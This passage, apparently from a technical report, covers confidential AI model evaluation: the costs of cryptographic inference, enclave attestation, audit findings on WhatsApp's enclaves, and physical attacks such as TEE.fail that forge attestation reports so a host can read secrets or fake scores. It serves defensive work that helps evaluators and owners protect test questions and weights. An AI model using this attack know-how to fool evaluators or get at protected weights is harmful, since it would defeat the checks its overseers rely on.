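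These figures are not a ranking. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of the 62 systems and found only one that researchers had tested under matching conditions. Secondary reports also differ, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about eight minutes per token, not 14. The same paper cites benchmarks in which enclaves added less than 7% to the running time.

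The overall gap is clear despite these differences. Cerium took 43 seconds on eight B200 GPUs to do what a single one did in 0.02 seconds without encryption. Das and colleagues also found that the largest dense model run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024. Public models had reached about a trillion by 2025. Larger models have been run with cryptographic protection, including one with 70 billion parameters, but that run encrypted only part of the computation. Some schemes reduce the computation needed by shuffling the weights or intermediate values instead of encrypting them, but attackers have recovered weights from such schemes.

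Das and colleagues projected the costs for bigger models from the published measurements.

| System | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 115 s per token, 58 GB sent, 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s per token, 188 GB sent, 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA | 27 minutes per token, 21 GB sent | 2.6 hours per token, 119 GB sent |
| BumbleBee | 2.3 hours per token, 18 GB sent | 13 hours per token, 43 GB sent |
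| NEXUS, one question at a time | 4 hours per token | 23 hours per token |

Even with faster processors, sending the data for one token from a 70-billion-parameter model would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

The time a cryptographic test takes depends heavily on the length of the answers and the size of the model. If the institute's 300 chemistry questions were short and multiple-choice, it could test an 8-billion-parameter model in under two hours at TurboFHE's speed. If each answer ran to 200 tokens on a 405-billion-parameter model, the test would take about nine months at SIGMA's projected speed, not counting the time to create and move the keys. A long agent test would take too long to be practical.

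### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any affected scheme, and no public information connects the weaknesses to secret sharing or homomorphic encryption.

Quantum computers may threaten enclaves, which commonly sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is at risk. It's therefore worth asking the enclave hardware supplier when it will replace these keys.

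A separate set of results that Anthropic published in November is more relevant to homomorphic encryption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE, the mathematical problem CKKS depends on. The attack is not practical today and would need a large quantum computer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack's advantage appears when a setting called the ring degree is extremely large. Current US standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, while *Cachemir* (2026), a homomorphic system for generating text, uses 65,536. The research is therefore worth following if the test questions must stay secret for decades, since someone could store the encrypted questions now and decrypt them later.

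### What an intermediary can see and block

An intermediary can do several quite different jobs, and the contract should say which ones it has.

| Role | What it can see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Host, which runs the machines | Everything on an ordinary machine; mainly the size and timing of traffic with a working enclave; one set of shares in multi-party computation | The whole test, by switching it off |
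| Key holder, which controls decryption | Anything encrypted for its key, if it also obtains the encrypted data | Access to the data or the result |
| Code reviewer | The submitted code, including any questions written into it | Any run that needs its approval |
| Output checker | The results awaiting release, which may quote questions or expose the model's internals | The release of a result |
| Verifier, which checks the evidence afterwards | Attestation reports, proofs and logs, usually without the questions or weights | Nothing during the test, though it can refuse to confirm the result |

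Some combinations of roles undo the protection. A host that also holds the decryption key can read everything it stores. The dealer that prepares Beaver triples poses a similar risk because it knows all the masks. In the earlier example, a dealer that knew $a$ was 20 and saw the published 84 could add them and recover the secret weight of 7. The dealer should therefore have no access to the parties' messages.

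If the owner hosts an ordinary remote-execution system, an outside reviewer can keep the code from the owner's staff during approval, but the questions still pass through the owner's machines in readable form. To hide them, the reviewer has to host the test as well, and then the owner must trust the reviewer with the weights. An enclave avoids this by letting the reviewer approve the program while the questions and weights arrive separately in encrypted form.

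The output checker's job takes more judgement than the other roles. In the chemistry test, someone with no knowledge of chemistry can easily check a single percentage. But if the institute wants to release sample answers, the checker has to understand both the chemistry and what might reveal the owner's methods. It may be better to appoint two checkers, each able to block a release, than to look for one organisation that both sides trust with everything.

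### Making the choice

The two sides can settle most cases by working through these steps in order.

1. Decide whether the owner may read the questions and the code. If it may, and the evaluator trusts the owner to return honest results, use supervised remote execution. It works for any size of model and is the easiest way to study internals. If the evaluator doubts the results, the parties should add a verifier or run the code in an enclave.

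2. If the questions must stay secret and the model has more than about 13 billion parameters, rule out cryptography for running the whole model. Use an enclave if both sides accept the chip maker and the host. When distrust is high, a host independent of both is preferable.

3. If the model is smaller and either side won't trust the hardware, consider cryptography. Homomorphic encryption suits short answers when the owner can run the model on its own machines. Two-party computation is better when the owner wants the protocol itself to hide the weights, but it needs a fast connection. If the test requires long answers, shorten it or reconsider an enclave.

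4. Ask whether each side fears a curious partner or a dishonest one. Most cryptographic systems only protect against curiosity, so an evaluator who suspects that the owner will switch models needs separate evidence of what ran.

5. If the model is too large for cryptography and the parties reject enclaves, look for an intermediary that both will trust to see the questions and the weights. Otherwise, reduce the part of the study that has to be secret.

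The last option is more promising than its speed suggests, because the secret part of a study can be much smaller than the model. Suppose an evaluator has a secret classifier that detects deceptive answers, and the owner has transcripts it can't share. The owner could encrypt short passages and send them to the evaluator, who would run the classifier on them without being able to read them. The evaluator would then return encrypted scores for the owner to decrypt. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on encrypted text in 4.9 seconds using eight H100 GPUs. A classifier of that size could check a sample of several thousand passages a day, regardless of the size of the model that wrote them.

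## Setting up an enclave and checking what runs in it

While a model answers the institute's chemistry questions, the questions and the weights have to be unencrypted in the same computer. The enclave's hardware stops the computer's operator from accessing them, with little extra work. Checking the program through attestation takes more work, because the two sides have to agree on the software, strip it down and confirm that the hash in the attestation report matches it.

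### How the chip keeps the host out

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system fails if these secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

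The chip protects an enclave's data with a separate memory key, which it generates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so a host that copies the memory gets only scrambled data. On AMD processors the encryption also depends on each block's physical address, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes an enclave system that summarises users' messages. This means a host can't move an encrypted block to another address and have it decrypt correctly. Software inside the enclave has to encrypt anything it writes to disk.

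Some enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, isolate a single running program. Others, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. SGX leaves the operating system outside the trusted computing base, but *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that SGX is hard to program, runs a limited range of software and slows that software down. A virtual machine runs ordinary software unchanged, but adds a whole operating system to the trusted computing base. Tests of large models generally need a virtual machine, because NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs works only with that kind of enclave.

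### Adding a GPU

A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, and it connects to the processor through hardware that the host controls. NVIDIA publishes few details of how its protected mode secures this connection. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the design by monitoring NVIDIA's drivers and reading its patents (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a shared secret and derive a set of encryption keys from it. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the CPU and the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there, and it sends results back the same way.

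A firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned the registers of an H100 GPU, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero in protected mode. Another 1,042 registers still returned values, and no public documentation explains what they are. They also found that the driver encrypted its commands to the GPU but not all the bookkeeping data around them. A host could use that data to track the commands, and perhaps to reorder, repeat or drop some. The leaks they confirmed did not expose prompts or weights, but the researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

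Sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source system for running language models in enclaves, describes the memory as encrypted. Meta, which uses the chip in its service, lists the lack of encryption as a weakness, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also describes the memory as unencrypted. The links between H100s are unencrypted too, which matters for any model too large for one GPU. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). An attacker would need physical access to exploit unencrypted memory or links.

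### One attestation from start to finish

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single byte of that file. In the chemistry test, the institute would check the enclave as follows.

1. The virtual machine starts, and the system hashes each layer of software before running it. A common method keeps a running value, $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i))$, where $L_i$ is the next layer, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. The final value depends on every byte loaded and on the order of loading. It should also cover the settings passed to the operating system at startup, because otherwise the host could change them unnoticed, as *Kettle* (2026) points out.

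2. The institute sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.

3. The enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It hashes the nonce $n$ together with the public key $k$ and places the result, $H(n \,\|\, k)$, in its report.

4. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for its own signed report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings. It compares these with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

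5. The processor signs the main report. This contains the final hash of the software, the value from step 3, the firmware versions and whether anyone can run the enclave in debug mode, which would let them watch it work.

6. The institute traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate and recomputes $H(n \,\|\, k)$. It then checks that debug mode is off, that the firmware is recent and that the software hash is the one it expected.

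7. If everything matches, the institute encrypts the key to its questions with the enclave's public key and sends it. The owner makes the same checks before sending the key to the weights.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. WhatsApp's system lacked one when Trail of Bits audited it before launch, as described in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and keys, then used them indefinitely to run a fake server that passed every check. Meta fixed the problem by putting a random number from the user's device in each report.

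Including the public key in the report prevents a different attack. Otherwise, an attacker could show the institute a genuine enclave's report with the attacker's own public key, read the questions, and forward them to the enclave. The answers would be correct, so the test would look normal. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the general point that a valid identity and a valid report aren't enough if they belong to different machines.

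The auditors also found that WhatsApp's system accepted the patch level the firmware reported without verifying it, so old, compromised firmware could have reported a newer one. AMD's certificates offer a better check because the chip derives its signing key from both its fused secret and the firmware versions. The certificate for that key therefore shows which versions are running.

### Combining the two reports

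The institute needs to know that the processor and the GPU it has checked are working together. Meta's virtual machine checks the GPU as it starts and shuts down if the check fails. The user sees only the processor's report and relies on the measured software to have checked the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the processor's, so that one signature covers both.

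OpenPcc sends both reports to a verification service run by Intel, which returns a single signed token. The user's software checks the signature, the contents and the link to the enclave's public key. This is convenient, but it means the user must also trust Intel's service. The service supplies the nonce, and OpenPcc reuses each token for several minutes. The prototype also accepts processors whose firmware Intel's service has marked as out of date. An evaluator running a single secret test should use its own nonce and reject outdated firmware.

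Attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine is in a known data centre, where tampering with the hardware should be harder.

### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program, but not what that program does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. The institute can do this itself or rely on someone it trusts. If several people rebuild the program, any one of them can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

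Outsiders cannot rebuild most enclave software and get a matching hash. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 enclave applications and could reproduce the hashes of only ten, three of them with information that the developers had not published. Only 27 of the 115 came with both source code and something to compare a rebuild with.

The mismatches often had mundane causes. Build tools can insert the time or a folder name into the finished program, which changes the hash. One Microsoft project matched only when the researchers used the same folder path as the company's build server. An enclave version of the MongoDB database creates a new security certificate for every build, so its hash can never match. Intel TDX reports five measurements instead of one, and only two matched for the TDX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform. Secret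 Network's developers did not explain why.

Most of the sample used SGX and many projects were academic prototypes, so the failure rate doesn't predict how a carefully planned model test would go. But only one of the 12 developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed called reproducibility a priority, so an evaluator should ask for it before anyone writes the software. Build tools also seem to matter. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds succeeded, compared with about 5% of the 57 whose build system was unclear.

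Some layers will remain closed whatever tools the developers use.

| Layer | Can outsiders rebuild it? | What the evaluator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and security firmware | No | AMD or Intel |
| GPU firmware | No | NVIDIA and its reference hashes |
| NVIDIA's closed software libraries | No, but anyone can hash the copy that NVIDIA distributes | NVIDIA |
| The virtual machine's firmware and operating system | Yes, with the source and full build instructions | A rebuild |
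| The testing software | Yes, on the same conditions | A rebuild |
| The owner's inference code | Usually not, because it is secret | An attested build, or partly blacked-out code |
| The weights | Not applicable; a hash identifies the file but not the model the public uses | Separate evidence |

Trask and colleagues argue that the closed processor firmware is a limited risk, because every customer gets the same firmware and a host can't prepare a special version for one victim. That is a good answer to fears about the host, but the firmware could still have a flaw, or someone could put pressure on the manufacturer.

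Cloud companies can add closed software layers of their own. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a private chat system on Microsoft's Azure cloud and conceded that it required trusting Azure, whose virtual-machine code is closed. In Google's 2026 pilot, outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not reproduce its builds, which use private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model, so the evaluators were trusting the model's owner more than an ideal design would require.

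### When the source code is secret

An owner that won't publish its inference code can use an attested build. In the version that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, the owner sends its private source code and build settings to a separate enclave. The software in that enclave is either open source and reproducible, or available to the public in its finished form. It builds the program and signs a report containing

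$$(h_S,\; h_C,\; m_B),$$

where $h_S$ is the hash of the source, $h_C$ the hash of the settings and $m_B$ the measurement of the finished program. The institute sees these three values but not the code or the program. It can then check that $m_B$ also appears in the report from the enclave running the test.

This shows which source code the program came from but not that the code is safe, so somebody still has to read it. The two sides could appoint an auditor to examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, calculate $h_S$ and confirm that nothing in it copies the questions.

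Meta relies on a public log instead. An outside company, Cloudflare, records the hash of each program Meta deploys, and users' devices reject any program that isn't in the log. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs themselves to inspect, but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. The log makes it hard for Meta to deploy a special version secretly, but a bad version could run for some time before a researcher noticed. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to go further and publish all the software that serves its models in enclaves.

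### What to remove from the software

A program can still leak its data after it has been measured. For example, if the operating system allows remote login, an administrator could log in after attestation and change the code. OpenPcc's software therefore has no remote login, command shell, administrator account or tool for installing programs. It opens only one port, which handles model requests and attestation.

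Network access needs similar limits. NCC Group (2025), another auditor of WhatsApp's system, found that the host could have given the virtual machine extra network connections that could leak private data. Meta's current design has no network interfaces, and all traffic passes through a few controlled channels to the host.

Files that the host supplies are another danger. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclave loaded some settings after the system had taken its measurements. A malicious insider could have used one of these settings to load extra code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed. The host could also have supplied a hardware description that listed a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the hardware description. In general, the system should either measure an input or treat it as hostile, and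 testers should feed it malicious inputs.

The software that manages large groups of machines can undo these protections. Many companies use Kubernetes for this, and its administrators can run a standard command to open a session inside a virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that this gives administrators root access to the enclave, which lets them do almost anything inside it.

EnclaveX attests the application as well as the machine. A key service, running in its own enclave, first checks the reports from the processor and the GPU. A component of the virtual machine's operating system then hashes the application and signs the result. The service sends the decryption keys only to an application it recognises, so an administrator who opens a session doesn't receive them.

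This is a real improvement, but the application's memory has no extra encryption within the virtual machine, so EnclaveX relies on the operating system to stop an administrator from copying that memory. The prototype also skipped one of the checks on Intel's signature because it ran on a pre-production processor. It ignored GPU measurements that its verification software didn't recognise. Leaving out Kubernetes would be simpler for a single test on a single machine.

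### Who holds the keys

The rest of the design determines who can obtain the decryption keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) divides a service into the enclave that runs the model, the procedure for encrypting the model beforehand, and the environment in which developers build the enclave's software. The enclave should start with a general program for loading models, which should contain no secrets because anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it. The encrypted weights arrive separately, and a key service releases the decryption key after checking an attestation report.

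The owner can run this key service in several places.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | It may already support enclave checks | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the owner controls | Taking over the cloud account is no longer enough | The owner has to build and secure the service, and the traffic crosses an outside network |
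| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud company's service the most convenient. However, they note that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends protecting the most dangerous models at security levels that in effect require keeping the key inside the enclave. The institute has only 300 questions to protect, so it could more simply keep the key on its own computer, check the attestation report itself and send the key once.

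Pattern Labs and Anthropic also separate flaws in the underlying technology from risks that the designers introduce. For example, an attacker could probably extract the weights if the key service accepts an enclave in debug mode, or if too many people can edit the rules for releasing the key. An old enclave with a known flaw is just as dangerous if the service still accepts its hash, because an attacker can restart it and request the key. The owner should therefore withdraw the enclave's permission to receive the key as soon as the test ends. The owner can also keep the key service offline until the test begins and log every release of the key.

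In a secret test, each side also needs to know that the other can't change the program after the checks. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) addresses this with a list of the agreed components and rules, which software in the enclave locks before either side sends its data. The enclave signs the locked list with a key tied to its attestation report, so the institute and the owner can each confirm that they have approved the same arrangement. Neither can then replace the marking code or add a new output. Someone could still stop the test by shutting down the machine, but this would erase the unencrypted questions and weights, which exist only in its temporary memory.

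## Judging whether the hardware protection is strong enough

An enclave can pass every attestation check and still leak data. The checks only work if the chip behaves as its maker describes and nobody has tampered with the machine around it. So the owner and the evaluator must also consider who might want the questions or the weights, and how close they can get to the machine.

### What the chip makers promise against each attacker

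AMD (2020), a white paper that AMD's security bulletins still refer to, explains which attacks SEV-SNP is meant to stop and which it is not. AMD asks customers to trust its chip, its firmware and whatever software they put in the virtual machine. It assumes everything else on the host is malicious, including the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), the device drivers and other customers' machines. The table sorts possible attackers by position.

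| Attacker | What the enclave should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A remote outsider | Reading or changing protected memory, even after breaking into the host | Flaws in the software inside the enclave |
| An administrator at the cloud company | The same, plus replacing data with an older copy or secretly returning to old firmware | Switching the machine off, and clues from timing and patterns of memory use |
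| Someone who can touch the machine | Reading the memory chips after removing them | Tampering with the memory while the machine runs |
| The chip maker | Nothing | Faulty or deliberately weakened chips, and false attestation reports |

AMD accepts that patterns of memory use can reveal which program is running, because it considers the data more sensitive than the program. That is reasonable for the institute in the chemistry test, which has already agreed on the program with the owner. It is less reassuring for an owner whose inference code is secret.

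No enclave protects against its own manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid report for any software, even without the chip. She considers it unacceptable to rely only on chip makers from one country when checking compliance with an international treaty, because a government could pressure them. An institute testing a commercial model can probably accept that risk, unless it works for a government that distrusts the chip maker's government.

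### Software flaws disclosed in 2026

Enclaves exist mainly to keep out the host's administrators, but researchers keep finding ways to break that protection. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that an attacker using only software could read and alter the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and could also forge attestation reports. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a different software attack that lets the host interfere with a program inside an AMD enclave.

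AMD's bulletin on the flaw behind FABRICKED, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), mentions only a possible loss of integrity and gives a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The researchers could also read private data, so an evaluator should plan for a loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

Firmware updates fix this flaw, and the bulletin gives the lowest version number that an attestation report should show: 0x1D for EPYC 7003 processors, 0x1C for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 0x5 for the 9005 series. The 7003 processors must also report a particular mitigation setting. These versions are only a minimum, because AMD (2026) announced further flaws in May that a host administrator could exploit, and these also have firmware fixes.

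AMD released the FABRICKED fixes for these server processors in November and December 2025 but did not publish the bulletin until April 2026. Until then, an evaluator had no public reason to reject the older firmware. Requiring the newest version available on the day of the test is therefore safer than accepting any version with no known flaw.

### The physical attacks of autumn 2025

Firmware updates help much less against three attacks that academic researchers disclosed in autumn 2025: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server, because the attacker has to attach a device to its memory. The devices for Battering RAM and WireTap cost $50 to $1,000, according to *Security Highlight* (2025) by Keysight, which sells electronic test equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on the device in *TEE.fail*, although earlier work had put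 the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the attack gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which puts Intel's SGX attestation keys at risk |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
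| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and, on AMD, a signing key belonging to a program in the enclave |

The attestation keys matter most because an attacker who has one can run any software on an ordinary computer and sign a report that it is running in a genuine enclave. Chuang and colleagues took such keys from Intel machines that had every update and the highest trust status.

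In the chemistry test, a dishonest host could use a stolen key to pass all the institute's checks. The nonce would be fresh, the software hash would match and the firmware would appear up to date. The institute would then send the decryption key for its questions to an unprotected machine, and the owner would send the decryption key for its weights. The host could also invent the score.

The problem also affects GPUs, although the researchers did not break NVIDIA's chip. NVIDIA's protected mode depends on the processor's enclave. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran GPU work with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's checks. Including the GPU's report in the processor's report would not prevent this, because the attacker can sign the combined report too.

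The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only weak reassurance, because such an attack may be hard to detect afterwards. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, says an attacker could use it without leaving a trace. The university says attackers might reach the machine through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

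### How the chip makers replied

Intel (2025) told the Battering RAM and WireTap teams that its memory encryption had never covered attackers with physical access, citing a paper it published in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to the later attack of that name, added two generations of Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 to the list of affected products but did not change the company's position.

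AMD took the same view. It planned no fixes for Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and in both cases referred to the limits in its 2020 white paper.

NVIDIA's position is less consistent. In August, before the attacks became public, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among NVIDIA's goals and excluded only "sophisticated" ones. It counted attacks using devices attached to a server's memory as basic. But NVIDIA leaves protecting that memory to the processor's maker, and both Intel and AMD exclude such attacks, so none of the three companies' hardware currently meets NVIDIA's stated goal.

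Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against. In their defense, the chip makers said years before the attacks that their protection did not cover physical attacks. But a cloud company has physical access to its own servers, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* still advertises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider". A buyer could easily read that as covering the whole company, when the hardware only keeps out the company's software and administrators. AMD's original reason for excluding physical attacks, given in 2020, was that they were very complex and needed considerable resources. That is hard to maintain when the equipment costs less than $1,000.

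Attacks outside the threat model can sometimes be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that also requires physical access, and AMD began releasing firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. The autumn attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. Server chips have to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes on Intel's earlier PC chips, so the makers chose a weaker form of encryption. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not change this with an update.

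Some newer hardware helps with part of the problem. Intel recommends the integrity mode on recent Xeon processors as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, but does not offer it as a remedy for TEE.fail. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can directly encrypt their connection to a compatible processor, which protects data moving between the two chips but not data in the processor's memory. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

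### Who should hold the machine

The party from whom the secret is kept should not hold the machine, unless someone else controls access to the building. This follows from Intel's own advice that anyone relying on an enclave should understand how well its location protects it. TEE.fail likewise says that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

If the model's owner hosts the chemistry test, the weights stay on its premises but the institute's questions are at risk. The owner also has the strongest motive to fake a good score. If the institute hosts it, the questions are safe but the weights are at risk, which an owner would rarely accept for a leading model.

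The rule matters less when the secret soon loses its value. An institute that will never reuse its 300 questions can accept some risk that they leak after the test, though a leak beforehand would still spoil the result. Model weights stay valuable for much longer, and a single successful theft is enough to expose them.

### Testing the remedies

**A neutral host.** Moving the test to an independent cloud company or a government laboratory satisfies the rule for both sides, but gives a third organisation physical access to both secrets. The host should have no stake in the score, and the contract should forbid either side's staff from visiting the machine alone. An independent host can be hard to find, because AI companies are major customers of the large cloud companies and sometimes run clouds themselves, as Google does.

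**Guarded sites.** If the owner has to host the test, an outside guard can control access to the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and separate management networks as ordinary data-centre precautions, and Gloria Z mentions cameras and locked cages. These measures work well against a technician acting alone. They are much weaker against a dishonest host that employs the guards, so the institute should have its own representative or an outside company guard the machine.

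The guarding also has to start well beforehand, because someone who copied an attestation key a month earlier could use it from somewhere else on the day of the test. A new machine, or one with a documented history, is safer than one the owner has had unsupervised for a year.

**Proof of location.** After TEE.fail, several companies that run enclaves launched Proof of Cloud, in which operators check that one another's servers are in data centres that restrict physical access. The scheme addresses a real weakness, because without it an attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and pass as a cloud company. Secret Labs, one of the founders, argues that restricting physical access makes the attack "effectively impossible", but it has an interest in saying so because TEE.fail broke the protection of its own network.

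A stricter version is a list of approved processors. Intel notes that a platform's owner can show which attestation certificates belong to its machines. If the institute accepts only one named processor in a guarded room, a key stolen from any other machine is useless. Neither version helps if the data centre belongs to a party the institute distrusts, such as the model owner, because that party has physical access to the approved machine.

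**Refusing old firmware** is necessary to defend against attacks like FABRICKED and takes almost no effort. It does not stop TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

The parties could run the same test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the scores. Someone faking the results would have to compromise both machines to make the scores match. But both machines would hold the questions and the weights, so a breach of either would reveal them.

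Suppose there is a probability $p$ that someone has compromised each machine, and that the two events are independent. The chances are then

$$P(\text{both results false}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{secrets leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^2.$$

If $p$ is 5%, using two vendors lowers the chance of an undetected false result from 5% to 0.25% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 9.75%. It therefore makes sense when a false result would do more harm than a leak, as it might if a government were relying on the score to allow a release.

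The real benefit is probably smaller than these figures. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so a single host with both machines could attack them together. Separate hosts would reduce that risk but give another company physical access. Both machines would also normally use NVIDIA GPUs, so any flaw in those would affect both runs. The institute could instead run all its questions on one machine and only some less sensitive ones on the other. That would expose fewer questions but provide weaker evidence about the main run, and the weights would still be in two places.

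For the chemistry test, arranging a neutral host with a named processor, a guarded cage and current firmware seems a better use of effort than adding a second vendor. An institute that can't get a neutral host should at least insist on controlling access to the cage.

### The UK's secure infrastructure programme

The British government is looking for stronger protection than current products offer. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), published in January, announced a research programme that aims to protect model weights and other sensitive data from theft and tampering. The government's technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre run the programme jointly. The government asked companies and researchers for evidence by the end of February to help it choose research priorities and plan technical pilots in a controlled environment, but it was not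 yet offering contracts or funding.

Three of the eight proposed research areas are directly relevant to outside testing. One is "verifiable confidential compute", which includes making enclaves more resistant to side channels, which leak information indirectly through timing and memory use. Another would extend attestation across the whole system, from hardware and firmware to model weights and the components of AI agents. The programme may also look for ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

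None of the eight areas specifically mentions physical tampering, although the government asked respondents which threats they consider most significant. A pilot with an independently guarded machine would be especially useful to evaluators because it could test the building's security together with the chip's.

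## Letting outsiders run code on data they never see

An evaluator that doesn't mind the owner reading its code can often use supervised remote execution instead of an enclave. PySyft, OpenMined's free software for this, lets researchers write ordinary Python code and test it on a mock version of the asset before they submit it.

The idea predates PySyft. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares it with the US government's research data centres, where approved researchers write their analysis at a secure computer and leave without the results. A staff member reviews the work, runs the code and sends them the results. With PySyft, researchers don't have to travel. The DataLad Handbook's *Collaborations on sensitive data with remote analyses* describes much the same exchange using a general tool for managing datasets, so the method doesn't depend on OpenMined.

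### From mock data to a released answer

The owner first loads the real data onto a server and publishes a mock version. In OpenMined's tutorial, the real data is a 100-row log of text from GPT-2, an early language model. The mock log has the same size, columns and data types, but its contents are invented.

The owner has to decide how closely the mock data should resemble the real data. A few genuine records or an old snapshot would guide the researcher better but reveal more. Invented values are safer but tend to be too regular. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when outside researchers studied LinkedIn's data in 2023, the mock data was smaller than the real data and followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers needed the mock data to write working queries, but it sometimes misled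 them, and they had to make repeated requests to learn what the real data was like.

Even a mock dataset built to reproduce known errors can fail to do so. *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023) describes how Britain's statistics office made an artificial version of its Covid survey to help debug a program that estimated infection rates. The office designed the artificial data to trigger the same errors as the real survey, but the program ran on it without errors. Analysts then looked for features that only the real data had, which led them to the faults. An owner should therefore publish a description of the real data's gaps, duplicates and extreme values along with the mock dataset, and the evaluator should plan for more than one run.

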